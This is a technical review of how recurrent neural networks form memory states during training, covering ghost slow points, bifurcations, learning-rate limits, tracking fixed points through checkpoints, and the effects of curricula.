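The same concentration makes ordinary gradient descent unstable. For a squared-error loss on the hidden states, one training step with learning rate r multiplies the error along a kernel direction with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − rλ. If r = 0.01 and λ = 1,000, this factor is −9, so the error changes sign and becomes nine times as large. A learning rate below 0.002 prevents this growth, but the error along a direction with eigenvalue 1 then takes about 350 steps or more to halve.

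Natural gradient methods address this by rescaling the update with the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which here is DᵀD. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel, so the rescaling shortens the step where the states are most sensitive. Inverting the whole matrix takes a lot of computation in a large network. Hazelden and Shea-Brown instead find the few leading directions by repeated multiplication, rescale the update along those, and use ordinary gradient descent for the rest.

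In the student–teacher experiment, correcting one direction made the loss curve much smoother with little extra computation. The large drops in loss at the bifurcations remained, which suggests that they reflect changes in the network's dynamics rather than oversized steps.

In the joint task, correcting one direction did not remove the large swings in the loss, but correcting three did, and the loss then fell steadily. Three directions would be expected if the fixed points contribute one and the orbit two. Hazelden and Shea-Brown did not show that these were the three directions corrected, and they present the result only as supporting evidence.

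### A transition caused by the input

The largest network they examined had learned 15 tasks from a family that Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* to study how networks reuse dynamics across tasks. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, one set of inputs identifies the task, four noisy channels carry the stimulus, and another input controls fixation. In the MemoryPro task, the network must remember a direction on a circle, which trained networks do with a ring of stable fixed points.

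Hazelden and Shea-Brown kept the trained weights constant and gradually changed the fixation input from its value in the response period to its value in the memory period. At the response end, the MemoryPro network had one stable fixed point. Near the memory end, it had a ring-like family of fixed points that could hold the stimulus. The kernel was largest in the range of inputs where the fixed points changed, and it also peaked at particular inputs in the other tasks.

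The result shows that the kernel can help locate a change in a network's fixed points without a full search for them. But the input caused the transition, rather than training, so the result doesn't show how the ring formed or whether gradient descent concentrated on one direction as it formed.

### Limits of the local theory

Hazelden and Shea-Brown describe their theory as local and restricted to trials of finite length. It assumes that a single bifurcation dominates and that the critical direction interacts only weakly with the others. They warn that closely spaced bifurcations, strong coupling between directions, and transitions driven by input can violate these assumptions. A large kernel with a low effective rank does not prove that a bifurcation has happened, because a change in slow dynamics, such as the approach of a ghost point, can look similar. They recommend these measures to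 complement searches for fixed points.

The theory also doesn't explain how training reaches a bifurcation. In the pitchfork form, μ is multiplied by x, so changing μ has no effect when x is zero, however close the bifurcation is. Large networks can have a similar problem, because a weight's immediate effect is proportional to the activity it multiplies. Hazelden and colleagues show that gradient descent discards any part of the error signal that doesn't overlap with the pattern of this activity across time steps and trials.

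Two GRUs trained on a version of MemoryPro demonstrated the problem. One had standard initial weights and a single stable fixed point at zero when the input was off. Its activity died away before the response period, when it had to produce its answer. Under ordinary gradient descent, it learned one of the three components of the target output and then stalled. The other GRU began with five stable fixed points away from zero, which kept its activity going, and it learned the whole task.

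The stalled network was capable of learning the whole task. When Hazelden and colleagues trained it from the same initial weights with Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales updates using matrices estimated from past gradients, new activity appeared around training step 750 and the network learned the missing components. The kernel's alignment with those components began to rise before the new activity was clearly visible in the hidden states.

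## Memory from slow points that are not yet fixed points

Just before a saddle-node bifurcation, a slow point can hold the hidden state for the length of a trial, even though no new fixed point exists yet. Dinc and colleagues built a theory of learning on this effect. In their theory, training can create a usable memory by slowing the network's dynamics in one region of state space, and on some tasks, crossing the bifurcation destroys what the network has learned.

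### What makes a slow point a ghost

The theory concerns continuous-time networks, dx/dt = f(x), where x is the hidden state. At a slow point x\*, the speed ‖f(x)‖ has a local minimum above zero, so the derivative of ½‖f‖² is zero, which gives

J(x\*)ᵀ f(x\*) = 0

where J is the Jacobian of f. J therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1 in discrete time. The slow point is a ghost if all the other eigenvalues have negative real parts, which draws nearby states into a narrow channel.

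Let κ be the distance from the ghost, measured along the direction of flow. Close to the ghost,

dκ/dt ≈ γ + βκ²

Here γ is the speed at the ghost and β measures how quickly the speed rises on either side. There is no term proportional to κ, because the eigenvalue in this direction is zero. Measuring κ in units of 1/β leaves a single parameter, r = γβ:

dκ/dt = r + κ²

This is the saddle-node normal form with its signs reversed. It has two fixed points, at ±√(−r), when r is negative and none when r is positive. A ghost occurs when r is small and positive.

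### How long the state takes to pass

If the state starts at the ghost, so that κ(0) = 0, the solution is κ(t) = √r tan(√r t). It reaches infinity at the escape time

t\* = π / (2√r)

In a real network, higher-order terms stop κ from growing without limit, but by then the state has left the channel. To delay a response by T, the network needs r\* = π²/(4T²), which is about 0.025 for T = 10 and 0.00025 for T = 100. T is in units of the neurons' time constant, so if that constant is 10 ms, T = 100 is one second.

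The state spends nearly all of the delay close to the ghost. For T = 100, κ is 0.016 at time 50, 0.10 at time 90 and 1.0 at time 99. A readout with a κ threshold of 1 or more therefore switches on almost exactly at T.

Such a memory is easy to disturb. At T = 100, a nudge of 0.016 along the channel at the start of the trial halves the delay, whereas a stable fixed point would shrink a nudge of that size. The weights also need fine adjustment. To get the delay right to within 5%, r must be within about 10% of its target, or 0.000025 for T = 100.

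### The largest usable learning rate

Dinc and colleagues trained this one-parameter model on a delayed-activation task. The model receives no input and must output 0 for a time T, then 1 for another T. The output is a sigmoid of c(κ − κ̄), where κ̄ is the threshold and c, the confidence, sets how sharply the output switches.

If c and κ̄ are both very large, the output simply switches from 0 to 1 at t\*. The loss is then the time spent giving the wrong output, divided by T:

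L(r) = |1 − t\*/T| if t\* is below 2T, and L(r) = 1 otherwise

The loss is zero at r\*, where it has a sharp point like the bottom of a V. Just above r\*, its slope is 2T²/π² and does not shrink as r approaches r\*, so gradient descent with a fixed learning rate keeps overshooting. Below r\*/4, the loss is flat because the switch would come after the trial ends.

To stay out of the flat region, a step from r\* has to be shorter than ¾r\*, or 3π²/(16T²). Dividing this distance by the slope gives the largest usable learning rate, in the form derived by Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*:

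α\* = (3π⁴/32) T⁻⁴ ≈ 9.1 T⁻⁴

| | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target r\* | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Upper edge of the flat region, r\*/4 | 0.0062 | 0.000062 |
| Slope of the loss just above r\* | 20 | 2,000 |
| Largest usable learning rate | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

A delay ten times as long leaves a hundredth of the margin for error and makes the slope a hundred times as steep, so the learning rate must be 10,000 times smaller. (Dinc and colleagues do not divide the loss by T at first, so their limit on the learning rate falls as T⁻⁵.) If the response period is much shorter than the delay, the flat region begins closer to r\*. Kurtkaya and colleagues show that the limit is then about (π⁴/4) × (response period) × (delay)⁻⁵.

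The small learning rate makes long delays slow to learn. If r starts at 0.1 and training uses the largest usable learning rate, the model needs about 17 training steps to reach its target for T = 10 and about 1.8 million for T = 100.

Learning in the model is also abrupt. In one run with T = 100, Dinc and colleagues started r at ten times its target, r\*. The loss fell slowly for about 1,500 training steps and then dropped suddenly, because its slope is about 32 times smaller at 10r\* than at r\*. At the learning rate they used, r takes about 1,510 steps to fall to 2r\* and about 23 more to reach r\*. Because r stayed positive throughout, the sudden improvement involved no bifurcation.

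### Oscillation and the no-learning zone

When the learning rate is below the largest usable value, r eventually oscillates around its target. Suppose T = 100, the learning rate is half that limit and r starts just above r\*. After each of the next five training steps, the output switches at times 126, 85, 93, 108 and 87, respectively. The model has roughly learned the task, but its loss never settles.

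Above the limit, a step can move r into the flat region, which Dinc and colleagues call the no-learning zone. The gradient there is zero although the loss is 1, so training stops.

This zone begins before the bifurcation. When r is between 0 and r\*/4, no fixed point exists, but the state passes the ghost too late. A small weight change might move the switch from time 250 to time 245, which makes no difference to a trial that ends at 200. If r falls below zero, a stable fixed point appears at −√(−r) and the output never switches, but the loss is the same as when the switch comes too late.

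Completing the bifurcation is harmful here because nothing in the input marks the end of the delay. Under constant input, a network at a stable fixed point gives the same output indefinitely, so it cannot time its response. In the delayed classification task of Haviv and colleagues, a trigger marks when the network should respond, so the network can stay at a fixed point until then. The theory therefore shows that a bifurcation can prevent a network from timing a delay, but not that it harms the permanent storage of a discrete item.

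Standard refinements of gradient descent may not help. Dinc and colleagues point out that momentum, which adds up past updates, can carry r past its target and into the flat region. Adaptive methods take larger steps where gradients are small, which makes reaching the steep part of the loss riskier.

### Ghosts in low-rank networks

To test the theory in actual networks, Dinc and colleagues began with a recurrent weight matrix of rank one, W = mnᵀ, where m and n are vectors with one entry for each of 100 tanh units. The single number κ = nᵀx then follows its own equation,

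τ dκ/dt = −κ + nᵀ tanh(mκ + b)

where τ is the time constant and b holds the biases. Plotting the right-hand side against κ shows every fixed point and every ghost. For large positive or negative κ, the term −κ dominates, so such a network always has at least one fixed point. A ghost can only form locally, somewhere on the way to it.

The delay was 100 ms, or ten time constants. At a low learning rate, a ghost formed as the loss dropped and the gradient rose sharply. After every epoch, the network had exactly one fixed point in the examined range of κ, from −15 to 15, so it learned the delay without a bifurcation. At a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation trapped the state at negative κ, the output stayed at 0, and the gradient fell almost to zero.

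After a period of oscillation, the successful network's loss fell further as the speed began to rise more steeply on either side of the ghost, a change the one-parameter model cannot produce. The state then spent less time near the threshold, and the output switched more cleanly.

This extra freedom is one reason why Dinc and colleagues do not expect the exact formula for α\* to hold in full networks. There is another. If the loss depends on the weights only through r, gradient descent on the weights changes r by

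Δr = −α ‖∇r‖² · dL/dr

where ∇r is the gradient of r with respect to the weights. The formula therefore limits α‖∇r‖² rather than α itself. Dinc and colleagues leave out the factor ‖∇r‖² when they connect the model to networks. Because this factor can depend on the delay and change during training, the learning rate of a network need not follow the T⁻⁴ law.

Rank-one networks failed in practice on two tasks that required memory of a cue, so the researchers used rank-two networks, whose activity they could plot in a plane. In delayed cue discrimination, the network receives one of two cues and must report it after a delay, here 50 ms. The loss dropped sharply twice within the first 8,000 epochs. At the first drop, a bifurcation gave the network two attractors, one for each answer. The network could then distinguish the cues but answered too early. At the second drop, two ghosts formed, one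 for each cue, and delayed the answer.

In this network, the bifurcation produced two distinct answers and the ghosts set the timing. During the delay, the network stored the cue's identity through which ghost its state was passing.

The other task, delayed match-to-sample, presents a second cue after the delay, and the network has to report whether the two cues match. The solution was more complicated here, with several oscillations and nearby ghosts that slowed the state until the second cue arrived. That cue either moved the state onto a larger cycle, which produced a positive answer, or left it on a smaller one.

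### Ghosts in full-rank networks

Dinc and colleagues had to search for ghosts numerically in networks without a constraint on rank. They minimised speed and checked the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each minimum.

In a 100-unit network trained on cue discrimination, two new fixed points appeared during the main drop in loss, within roughly the first 200 epochs. A ghost formed later and delayed the response to one cue. For the other cue, the network's state followed a curved path, which also took up time. A second network, trained on match-to-sample with a 150 ms delay, had a ghost by epoch 1001 that delayed its response on every trial. It later added fixed points that helped it distinguish matches from mismatches.

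These examples show that a ghost can exist in a network with no rank constraint, where it is one mechanism among several. They are individual cases, so they do not establish how often ghosts form or how often networks learn without a bifurcation.

The failures at high rates were more general. On both cue tasks, full-rank networks stopped learning above a critical learning rate, and some runs ended with gradients of effectively zero. In one such network, most of the tanh units were not saturated, so saturation, a common cause of vanishing gradients, does not explain the failure.

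### More trainable ranks and less confident outputs

Dinc and colleagues tested two ways to make training more reliable. One was to let training adjust more ranks of the weight matrix than the solution needs. A rank-one network can solve the delayed-activation task, but the critical learning rate was nearly 100 times higher in full-rank networks. Part of that difference may come from the readout, because training could adjust it in the full-rank networks, while its confidence and threshold were fixed in the rank-one networks.

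One comparison used the same type of readout for networks of nine different ranks, from 1 to 100. Higher-rank networks learned in fewer epochs, though even full-rank networks sometimes got stuck. With full rank, the sharp drop in loss came up to 100 times sooner than with rank one. At a very high learning rate, only a few networks avoided the no-learning zone, and all of them had a rank of at least 10. Constraining the rank also changes the effective initial weights, which may account for some of the difference in speed.

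The other remedy was to reduce the confidence c. The no-learning zone is perfectly flat only if the output switches instantly. With a gentler sigmoid, the output depends slightly on κ even when κ is far from the threshold, so a small gradient remains. For a threshold of 10 and a state at κ = 0, the output is about 10⁻⁴⁴ if c = 10 and 0.27 if c = 0.1. The gentler setting gives a usable gradient, but it puts the output well above its target of 0. An intermediate confidence is therefore best, about 0.1 in the one-parameter model with T = 100.

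To test this in networks, the researchers trained 100 rank-one networks for 6,000 epochs with c = 10 and a learning rate of 0.02. Of these, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48 ended up in the no-learning zone. When they lowered c and continued training, the stuck networks recovered.

They also tried it on 100 full-rank networks trained on cue discrimination with noise and the Adam optimiser. Lowering the confidence at epoch 10,000 and then holding it fixed raised accuracy above that of networks left unchanged, in some cases to a perfect score. If they lowered it too far, the improvement did not last. Because changing only the output's confidence restarted learning, these experiments are good evidence that overconfident outputs help keep networks in the no-learning zone.

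### When training produces oscillations instead

A network can also delay a response by moving its state around a closed curve so slowly that the trial ends before a full turn. Kurtkaya and colleagues modelled this with x(t) = sin(2πrt), where r is now the number of turns per unit of time and the output is 1 whenever x is negative. The first half-turn must last for the delay T, so the target is r\* = 1/(2T).

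The loss again has a sharp minimum beside a flat region, but the largest usable learning rate falls more slowly with the delay than it does for a ghost. If the delay and response are equally long, the limit is T⁻²/24. This is 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ for T = 10, about half the limit for a ghost, and 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ for T = 100, about 46 times the limit for a ghost. If the response is much shorter than the delay, the limit falls as T⁻³.

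This suggests that slow points should be common at short delays and low learning rates, and that oscillations should replace them as either increases. The model cannot predict exactly where this transition happens, because r stands for a different quantity in each mechanism and a weight change may affect the two quantities by different amounts.

Rank-two networks behaved as the models suggest. With a delay of 75 ms, a learning rate of 1 led to failure, a rate of 0.01 to an oscillation, and a rate of 0.0001 to slow points. The mechanism could also change during training. In one run with a delay of 150 ms, the network had a line of slow points at epoch 40,000. The line had begun to curve by epoch 67,000 and had become an oscillation by epoch 130,000.

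Kurtkaya and colleagues trained about 80,000 networks. Most had 100 units and no constraint on rank, and learned a version of cue discrimination with delays of up to about 400 ms. To classify a trained network, the researchers ran it for another nine trial lengths after the trial and checked whether its activity kept repeating. For each learning rate, they estimated the delay beyond which networks no longer found a given kind of solution. They fitted a power law, learning rate ∝ (delay)^(−β), to these estimates.

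| Condition | Solutions that disappear beyond the boundary | Measured β | β in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task | Slow points | 4.05 ± 0.10 | 4 to 5 |
| Standard task | All solutions | 2.72 ± 0.07 | 2 to 3 |
| Output must return to 0 for 50 ms after the response | All solutions | 2.65 ± 0.23 | not derived |
| No delay, length of response varied | All solutions | 0.38 ± 0.02 | not derived |

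On the standard task, doubling the delay reduces the largest learning rate that still yields slow points by a factor of about 17, and the largest that yields any solution by a factor of about 6.6. When the task has no delay, doubling the response time reduces the limit by a factor of only 1.3. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from the delay rather than the length of the trial.

The agreement with the models is close, which was not guaranteed because the factor ‖∇r‖² is unknown. However, the power law for slow points held over a limited range, at high learning rates and delays up to about 100 ms (ten time constants). At longer delays, slow points became rarer than the law predicts, and the researchers presume that oscillations took their place.

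When the task also required the output to return to 0 after the response, the full-rank networks no longer produced slow points, and every successful network oscillated. A plausible reason is that a state that has passed a ghost tends to settle where the output is 1, while an oscillation eventually brings the output back to 0. Kurtkaya and colleagues note that their oscillation model can meet the new requirement by shifting only the output threshold. In rank-two networks, a return period of only 30 ms was enough to make oscillations predominate.

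The classification separates networks that keep oscillating from those that do not, but it does not locate slow points or count fixed points. A network in the slow-point group may have delayed its response with a ghost and then settled at a true attractor, as the rank-two network did in cue discrimination. The 80,000 networks therefore show how the delay and the learning rate affect whether networks develop slow passage or oscillation, but not how many went through a bifurcation during training.

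## Following memory states backwards through training checkpoints

To find out where a trained network's memory states came from, researchers examine checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at successive training steps. In their 2019 study of delayed classification, Haviv and colleagues introduced a way of doing this by starting with the finished network and following each memory backwards through the checkpoints.

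### The backtracking procedure

Working backwards solves a practical problem. An early network gives little indication of where in its state space a memory will later form, whereas the memories of a finished network are easy to locate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the finished network with a delay of 15 time steps and average the hidden states for each class.
2. Starting from each average, adjust the hidden state by gradient descent until its speed reaches a local minimum.
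3. Load the weights from the previous training step and repeat the descent, starting from the slow point just found.
4. Continue in the same way, one training step at a time.

The second step adapts the search that Sussillo and Barak developed for plain continuous-time networks. Haviv and colleagues held the input constant at the average of the noise images and found that other constant inputs gave qualitatively the same results. In the fully trained networks, the search led to a slow point for every class, where the network output the correct label.

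The procedure assumes that a single training step moves a slow point only a short distance, so that the descent can find it again. It also traces only the earlier forms of memories that are present at the end of training. For example, the two-unit network of Tino and colleagues gained an attractor during training and later lost it, and a search that started from the finished network would probably have missed that attractor.

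### When the tracked point jumps

The tanh unit x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + b) shows how tracking can fail. Let b = 0.1, and suppose training has raised w from 0.9 to 1.5. This gives the unit a second stable state, at −0.80. Tracking this state backwards gives the following results.

| w, going backwards | Tracked state | Speed there | What the search has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.80 | 0 | The new stable fixed point |
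| 1.4 | −0.72 | 0 | The new stable fixed point |
| 1.2 | −0.44 | 0.036 | A slow point |
| 1.01 | −0.20 | 0.098 | A slow point |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0 | The original stable fixed point |

The saddle-node bifurcation is at w ≈ 1.30. The tracked state doesn't jump there, and only its speed, which is no longer zero, shows that the fixed point has gone. The jump comes near w = 1, where the local minimum of speed also disappears and the search moves to the unit's other stable state. The unit has exactly one fixed point just before and just after this jump, so no bifurcation happens there. Treating the jump as the point where the memory forms would therefore date the memory too early in training.

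Widely spaced checkpoints make the mistake easier to make. If the only saved weights were w = 1.5 and w = 0.9, the search would jump directly from −0.80 to 0.50, and the bifurcation and the later loss of the slow point would look like one event. A search can also jump when no slow point has disappeared, because a large weight update can move a slow point so far that its old position is closer to a neighbouring one.

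Tracking is least reliable near a saddle-node, where one multiplier approaches 1 and a small change in the weights can move a fixed point far. If a multiplier instead reaches −1, or a complex pair reaches magnitude 1, the fixed point persists and only its stability changes, so the search can follow it through the bifurcation.

The appearance of a stable fixed point together with an unstable partner is better evidence for a saddle-node. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, snapshots only 0.1 time units apart show such pairs appearing and separating, and the eigenvalues confirm the type of bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown also plotted both stable and unstable fixed points over the course of training on their joint task. A search that starts only from the average state of each class isn't designed to find the unstable partners.

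### Two curricula with similar scores and different memories

Haviv and colleagues compared the two curricula that had made their task learnable. The class curriculum gradually added image classes, and the delay curriculum lengthened the trials from at most 6 time steps to 20. They trained GRUs and LSTMs, with 200 recurrent units for MNIST digits and 400 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which first passed through convolutional layers.

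The two curricula gave similar accuracy at the delays used in training. LSTMs correctly labelled 97.3% of new MNIST digits after the delay curriculum and 95.2% after the class curriculum. The figures for GRUs on new CIFAR-10 photographs were 72.0% and 69.8%.

The difference between the two curricula was larger at longer delays. Networks lost some classes as the delay grew, but those trained with the delay curriculum retained more than those trained with the class curriculum. This held for both unit types and both sets of images. In the plotted MNIST examples, the class curriculum also produced more spread-out clouds of hidden states after 20 steps and left fewer distinct fixed points after 1,000 steps.

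The slower a class's slow point, the more accurately the network could still report that class after 1,000 steps for MNIST or 500 for CIFAR-10. Haviv and colleagues found this trend for both unit types and both curricula, using ten networks for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. They found the same relationship in a delayed matching task, where the network had to decide whether two digits belonged to the same class. Ten networks of each type learned this task without a curriculum, so the relationship doesn't depend on training in stages.

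The theory of ghosts helps explain why networks with similar scores can have such different memories. Under its escape-time formula, a state must move 2,500 times more slowly to last 1,000 steps instead of 20. Training on 20-step trials does little to slow a network down that much. However, speed alone doesn't determine whether a memory lasts, because a saddle has zero speed but is unstable.

A network can even score well without any lasting memory state. *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* (2026) describes networks meant to sustain a localised bump of activity. When the researchers checked the output only over short periods, the networks reached high accuracy without stable attractors. The input set off a burst of activity in the right place, but the burst faded quickly once the input ended. The paper presents this as the default outcome of gradient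 descent on predictive tasks. That generalisation doesn't fit the networks of Haviv and colleagues, which kept some classes for 1,000 steps after training on trials of only 20 steps.

Haviv and colleagues found that networks with the same initial weights could reach different solutions to the same task, depending on the curriculum. This complicates a common view of trained networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation, states that networks trained on the same task differ widely in their weights but converge on the same arrangement of fixed points. Examining only the finished networks would reveal the different solutions but not how they arose.

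### Where the memory of a new class comes from

To explain the difference between the curricula, Haviv and colleagues tracked slow points through individual training runs on MNIST. Under the delay curriculum, the points slowed gradually throughout training. Under the class curriculum, the speeds of all the tracked points rose sharply whenever a new class was introduced. The classes introduced first did not have the slowest points, even though they had the most time to stabilise.

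The jumps could have meant that the search had switched to different slow points. To check this, the researchers measured how far each tracked point moved between the training step before a new class arrived and the step after. Each point consistently moved less than its distance to the other tracked points, including the point that would store the new class, so a mix-up between tracked points is unlikely. But the check comes from one training run, and it can't rule out a switch to a nearby slow point that nobody was tracking.

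They then traced the origin of each class separately, following its slow point backwards from 2,000 training steps before the next class was added to 2,000 steps before its own class was added. The slow point already existed at that earlier stage, in a region where the network output the label of an older class. Once training included the new class, the output at the slow point changed to the new label.

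Joining these short histories gave a branching diagram for one GRU network. The slow point for the digit 8 came from the region for 5. The point for 7 came from the region for either 3 or 4, but which one is unclear from the diagram. So in these runs, gradient descent built the new memories in parts of the state space that were already in use.

The diagram doesn't show how the network came to have separate slow points for 5 and 8. A single slow point may have split in two, or the region for 5 may already have contained an extra one. Haviv and colleagues call such events bifurcations in their supplement, but they measured the points' speeds rather than their multipliers, so their evidence doesn't show whether the bifurcation was a saddle-node, a pitchfork or another type.

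Adding a class also affected existing memories. Adding the 8 lowered accuracy for every older class, most of all for 5. The researchers measured this with noisier images than usual to make the losses easier to see.

To check whether this was typical, they examined all the class introductions in three GRU networks. They compared accuracy 1,000 training steps before each introduction with accuracy 4,000 steps after it. The class that had supplied the slow point lost significantly more accuracy than the average of the other classes. LSTMs showed the same pattern. With eight added classes per network, the GRU result is based on at most 24 introductions, and those within a network are not independent.

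Because the experimenters decided when to add each class, the timing is good evidence that the additions caused the jumps in speed. The reason 5 suffered most is harder to establish. Training the network to store 8 may have weakened the nearby memory of 5. But a handwritten 5 can look like an 8, and this similarity could both place the two digits close together in the state space and make the network confuse them, even if both memories were stable.

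Measuring accuracy loss at several delays would help separate these explanations. Confusion between similar images should reduce accuracy even at the shortest delay, whereas a weakened memory should reduce it more as the delay lengthens.

The comparison between curricula is good evidence that the choice of curriculum affects how long memories last, because the researchers controlled that choice. But it has a similar limitation, because the curricula differ in several ways, including how long the network trains on each class and how often the task changes abruptly. The link between speed and survival is also a correlation across classes, although Haviv and colleagues strengthened the case that speed plays a causal role by showing that penalizing it made memories last longer.

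### Why new attractors may form near old ones

*The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (Turner and Barak, 2023), a later study from the same laboratory, offers an explanation for why networks reuse existing states. Turner and Barak trained tanh networks on several tasks at once. Each task had its own input and output channels, so the channels did not force the tasks to share hidden states.

They reasoned as follows. At first, only the state at zero is stable, and the inputs for every task lead back to it. Once training on one task creates a stable state elsewhere, the inputs for another task tend to lead there too, because all the tasks use the same recurrent weights. If the network can reduce the loss on both tasks from that state, training does not have to create another. Otherwise, the new state should form nearby, because gradient descent changes the recurrent weights in proportion to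 the network's activity.

The same reasoning could apply to the digits. When Haviv and colleagues' network first received an 8, the image may have driven the network's state into the region for 5. The resulting weight changes would then have acted mainly through the units active there.

Turner and Barak followed the attractors through training in rank-two networks. One network had to store two binary values at once. At first, its only stable state was at zero. That state then became unstable as a pair of stable states appeared, one on each side of it, and a second pair appeared later. The trained network had four basins of attraction, one for each combination of values.

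The researchers also trained 30 networks on pairs of tasks in two conditions. In one, each trial involved a single task and the loss excluded the output for the other task. The two tasks then used the same attractor, and a linear classifier failed to separate their activity in nearly every network. In the other condition, the output for the inactive task had to stay at zero, and the tasks used separate attractors.

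This comparison is causal evidence that the task's demands determine whether a network develops separate attractors. The explanation for why a new attractor would form near an old one is less certain, because it rests on the gradient argument and on snapshots consistent with it.

Training history also mattered. Turner and Barak retrained networks that had developed separate attractors, using the condition that normally produces a shared one. The attractors stayed separate, even with added noise. So although gradient descent tends to reuse an existing attractor while a solution is forming, it doesn't necessarily merge attractors that have already formed.

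### Following changes in stability

Tracking is simpler when the same fixed point exists throughout training and only its stability changes. DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) studied a task where this happens in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*. Their networks had 32 hidden units and received a random sequence of the symbols a and b. The correct output for b was always 2. For a, it was 1 during the first half of each ten-step "day" and 2 during the second half. The input did not include the time of day, so the network had to track it internally.

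The researchers computed the fixed point for each constant symbol at every training step. At first, both fixed points were stable. The networks quickly learned the correct response to *b*, but for at least half of training, on average, they did little better than chance on *a*. During this plateau, the hidden state began to oscillate around the fixed points. The oscillations died away, but more slowly as training continued.

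Eventually, a pair of complex multipliers reached size 1. The fixed point became unstable and the network oscillated indefinitely around it, which matches a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. By the end of training, the oscillation repeated almost exactly every ten steps, so its phase could represent the time of day.

In 15 training runs, the largest multiplier at the fixed point for a had an average size close to 1 when accuracy on a passed 75%. The fixed point for b usually lost its stability slightly later, after accuracy on a had begun to rise, so in those runs its loss of stability cannot have started the improvement. The loss of stability at the fixed point for a may have started it. However, the networks were also developing oscillations that decayed more slowly before either bifurcation, and these could already have carried some information about the time. The order of events doesn't show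 which explanation is correct.

Tracking under constant input can also miss important changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks, which received random noise as input, to imitate systems that switch at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. They followed six 150-unit networks through training. In all six, activity first converged to a single fixed point, then went through a brief unstable phase, and finally circulated along closed orbits.

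These orbits contained slow regions that corresponded to different outputs, but the regions were not separate attractors. Without the noise, the trained networks again settled at a single fixed point. A search under zero input that compared only the beginning and end of training would therefore find one stable state both times, even though the network had learned to switch between discrete outputs. To detect this kind of change, researchers have to follow the network's activity under task input as well as its fixed points.

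## Counting fixed points when performance jumps

If a network cannot do its task without a new attractor, its performance should jump when that attractor forms. Researchers who have tracked both performance and fixed points through training disagree about whether this happens. Ribeiro and colleagues saw bifurcations but no link between them and jumps in performance. Haputhanthri and colleagues saw sudden gains coincide with bifurcations in some networks, but they also saw sudden gains in some networks that never went through a bifurcation.

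### Long-run behaviour at each epoch

Ribeiro and colleagues trained three types of recurrent network, each with 200 units: an ordinary LSTM, a stable LSTM, and an orthogonal network. After every update to the stable LSTM, they moved its weights back into the region where the network is contractive and so has only one fixed point. In the orthogonal network, every eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix has absolute value 1.

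At each epoch, they held the input constant, ran the network for hundreds of time steps, and then plotted its subsequent outputs and the change from each output to the next. In these plots, a fixed point appears as a single dot and a smooth oscillation as a closed curve. A bifurcation appears as a change in this pattern from one epoch to another.

In the sine-wave task, the input was a constant number and the network had to output a sine wave of amplitude 1 at the corresponding frequency. Always outputting zero would give a mean squared error of 0.5. The LSTM reached 0.0048 and the orthogonal network 0.0041, but the stable LSTM reached 0.49 because it could not sustain an oscillation.

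During training, the LSTM's fixed point lost its stability and an oscillation replaced it, a change called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the orthogonal constraint rules out this bifurcation, but the orthogonal network still learned to oscillate.

### Classifying sequences with and without bifurcations

The second task required a discrete memory. Each sequence contained two relevant symbols, each either p or q, among the distractors a, b, c and d. The network had to report which of the four ordered pairs it had seen, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The relevant symbols always came within the first 49 positions, so a longer sequence meant a longer wait before the answer.

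| Sequence length | LSTM | Stable LSTM | Orthogonal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 27% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 25% | 26% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 27% | 26% | 97.0% |

The stable LSTM succeeded at length 100, which shows that a network with a single fixed point can solve the task using transients. The LSTM's accuracy rose slowly and steadily over thousands of epochs. Transients become much less useful as the wait grows. If each step multiplies the difference between two classes by 0.95, that difference shrinks to 8% of its original size after 50 distractors and to 0.05% after 150.

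During training on sequences of length 100, the LSTM gained fixed points when the constant input was the symbol p. When the input was b, an oscillation replaced the fixed points. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this oscillation spurious because b has no bearing on the answer. They suggest that having several fixed points helped the LSTM solve sequences of length 200, which the stable LSTM failed to solve.

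The LSTM's results also depended on its initial weights. With one random seed, it suddenly found a solution that worked on new sequences. With another, it slowly reached over 90% accuracy on the training data but did no better than guessing on new sequences. Its failure at length 300 may therefore reflect the difficulty of training rather than a limit on what it can store.

The orthogonal network did best on long sequences, and its diagrams showed no bifurcation. It had a cloud of fixed points that moved during training but did not disappear. Ribeiro and colleagues believe the output layer learned to give these points different weights.

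An orthogonal network might have a cloud of fixed points instead of a few separate ones. Suppose its activation function never increases the difference between two values. An update then cannot move any two states further apart. If P and Q are fixed points and R lies on the straight line between them, the next state after R can be no further from P or from Q than R was. Only R meets both conditions, so R is a fixed point too. Such a network can preserve the difference between two memories, but it cannot pull a disturbed state back to one of two isolated attractors.

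### How strong the evidence against a link is

Ribeiro and colleagues reached their conclusion by comparing diagrams with training curves. They did not test statistically how often bifurcations coincided with jumps in performance. DelMastro and colleagues point out that one of the bifurcations in these experiments resembles the one they found at the end of a learning plateau.

The diagrams also show the network's behaviour under one constant input at a time. In the sine-wave task, training covered 100 frequencies, each with its own input and therefore its own map. Each bifurcation could abruptly improve the output at one frequency while the average loss fell gradually, if the fixed points for different inputs lost stability at different epochs.

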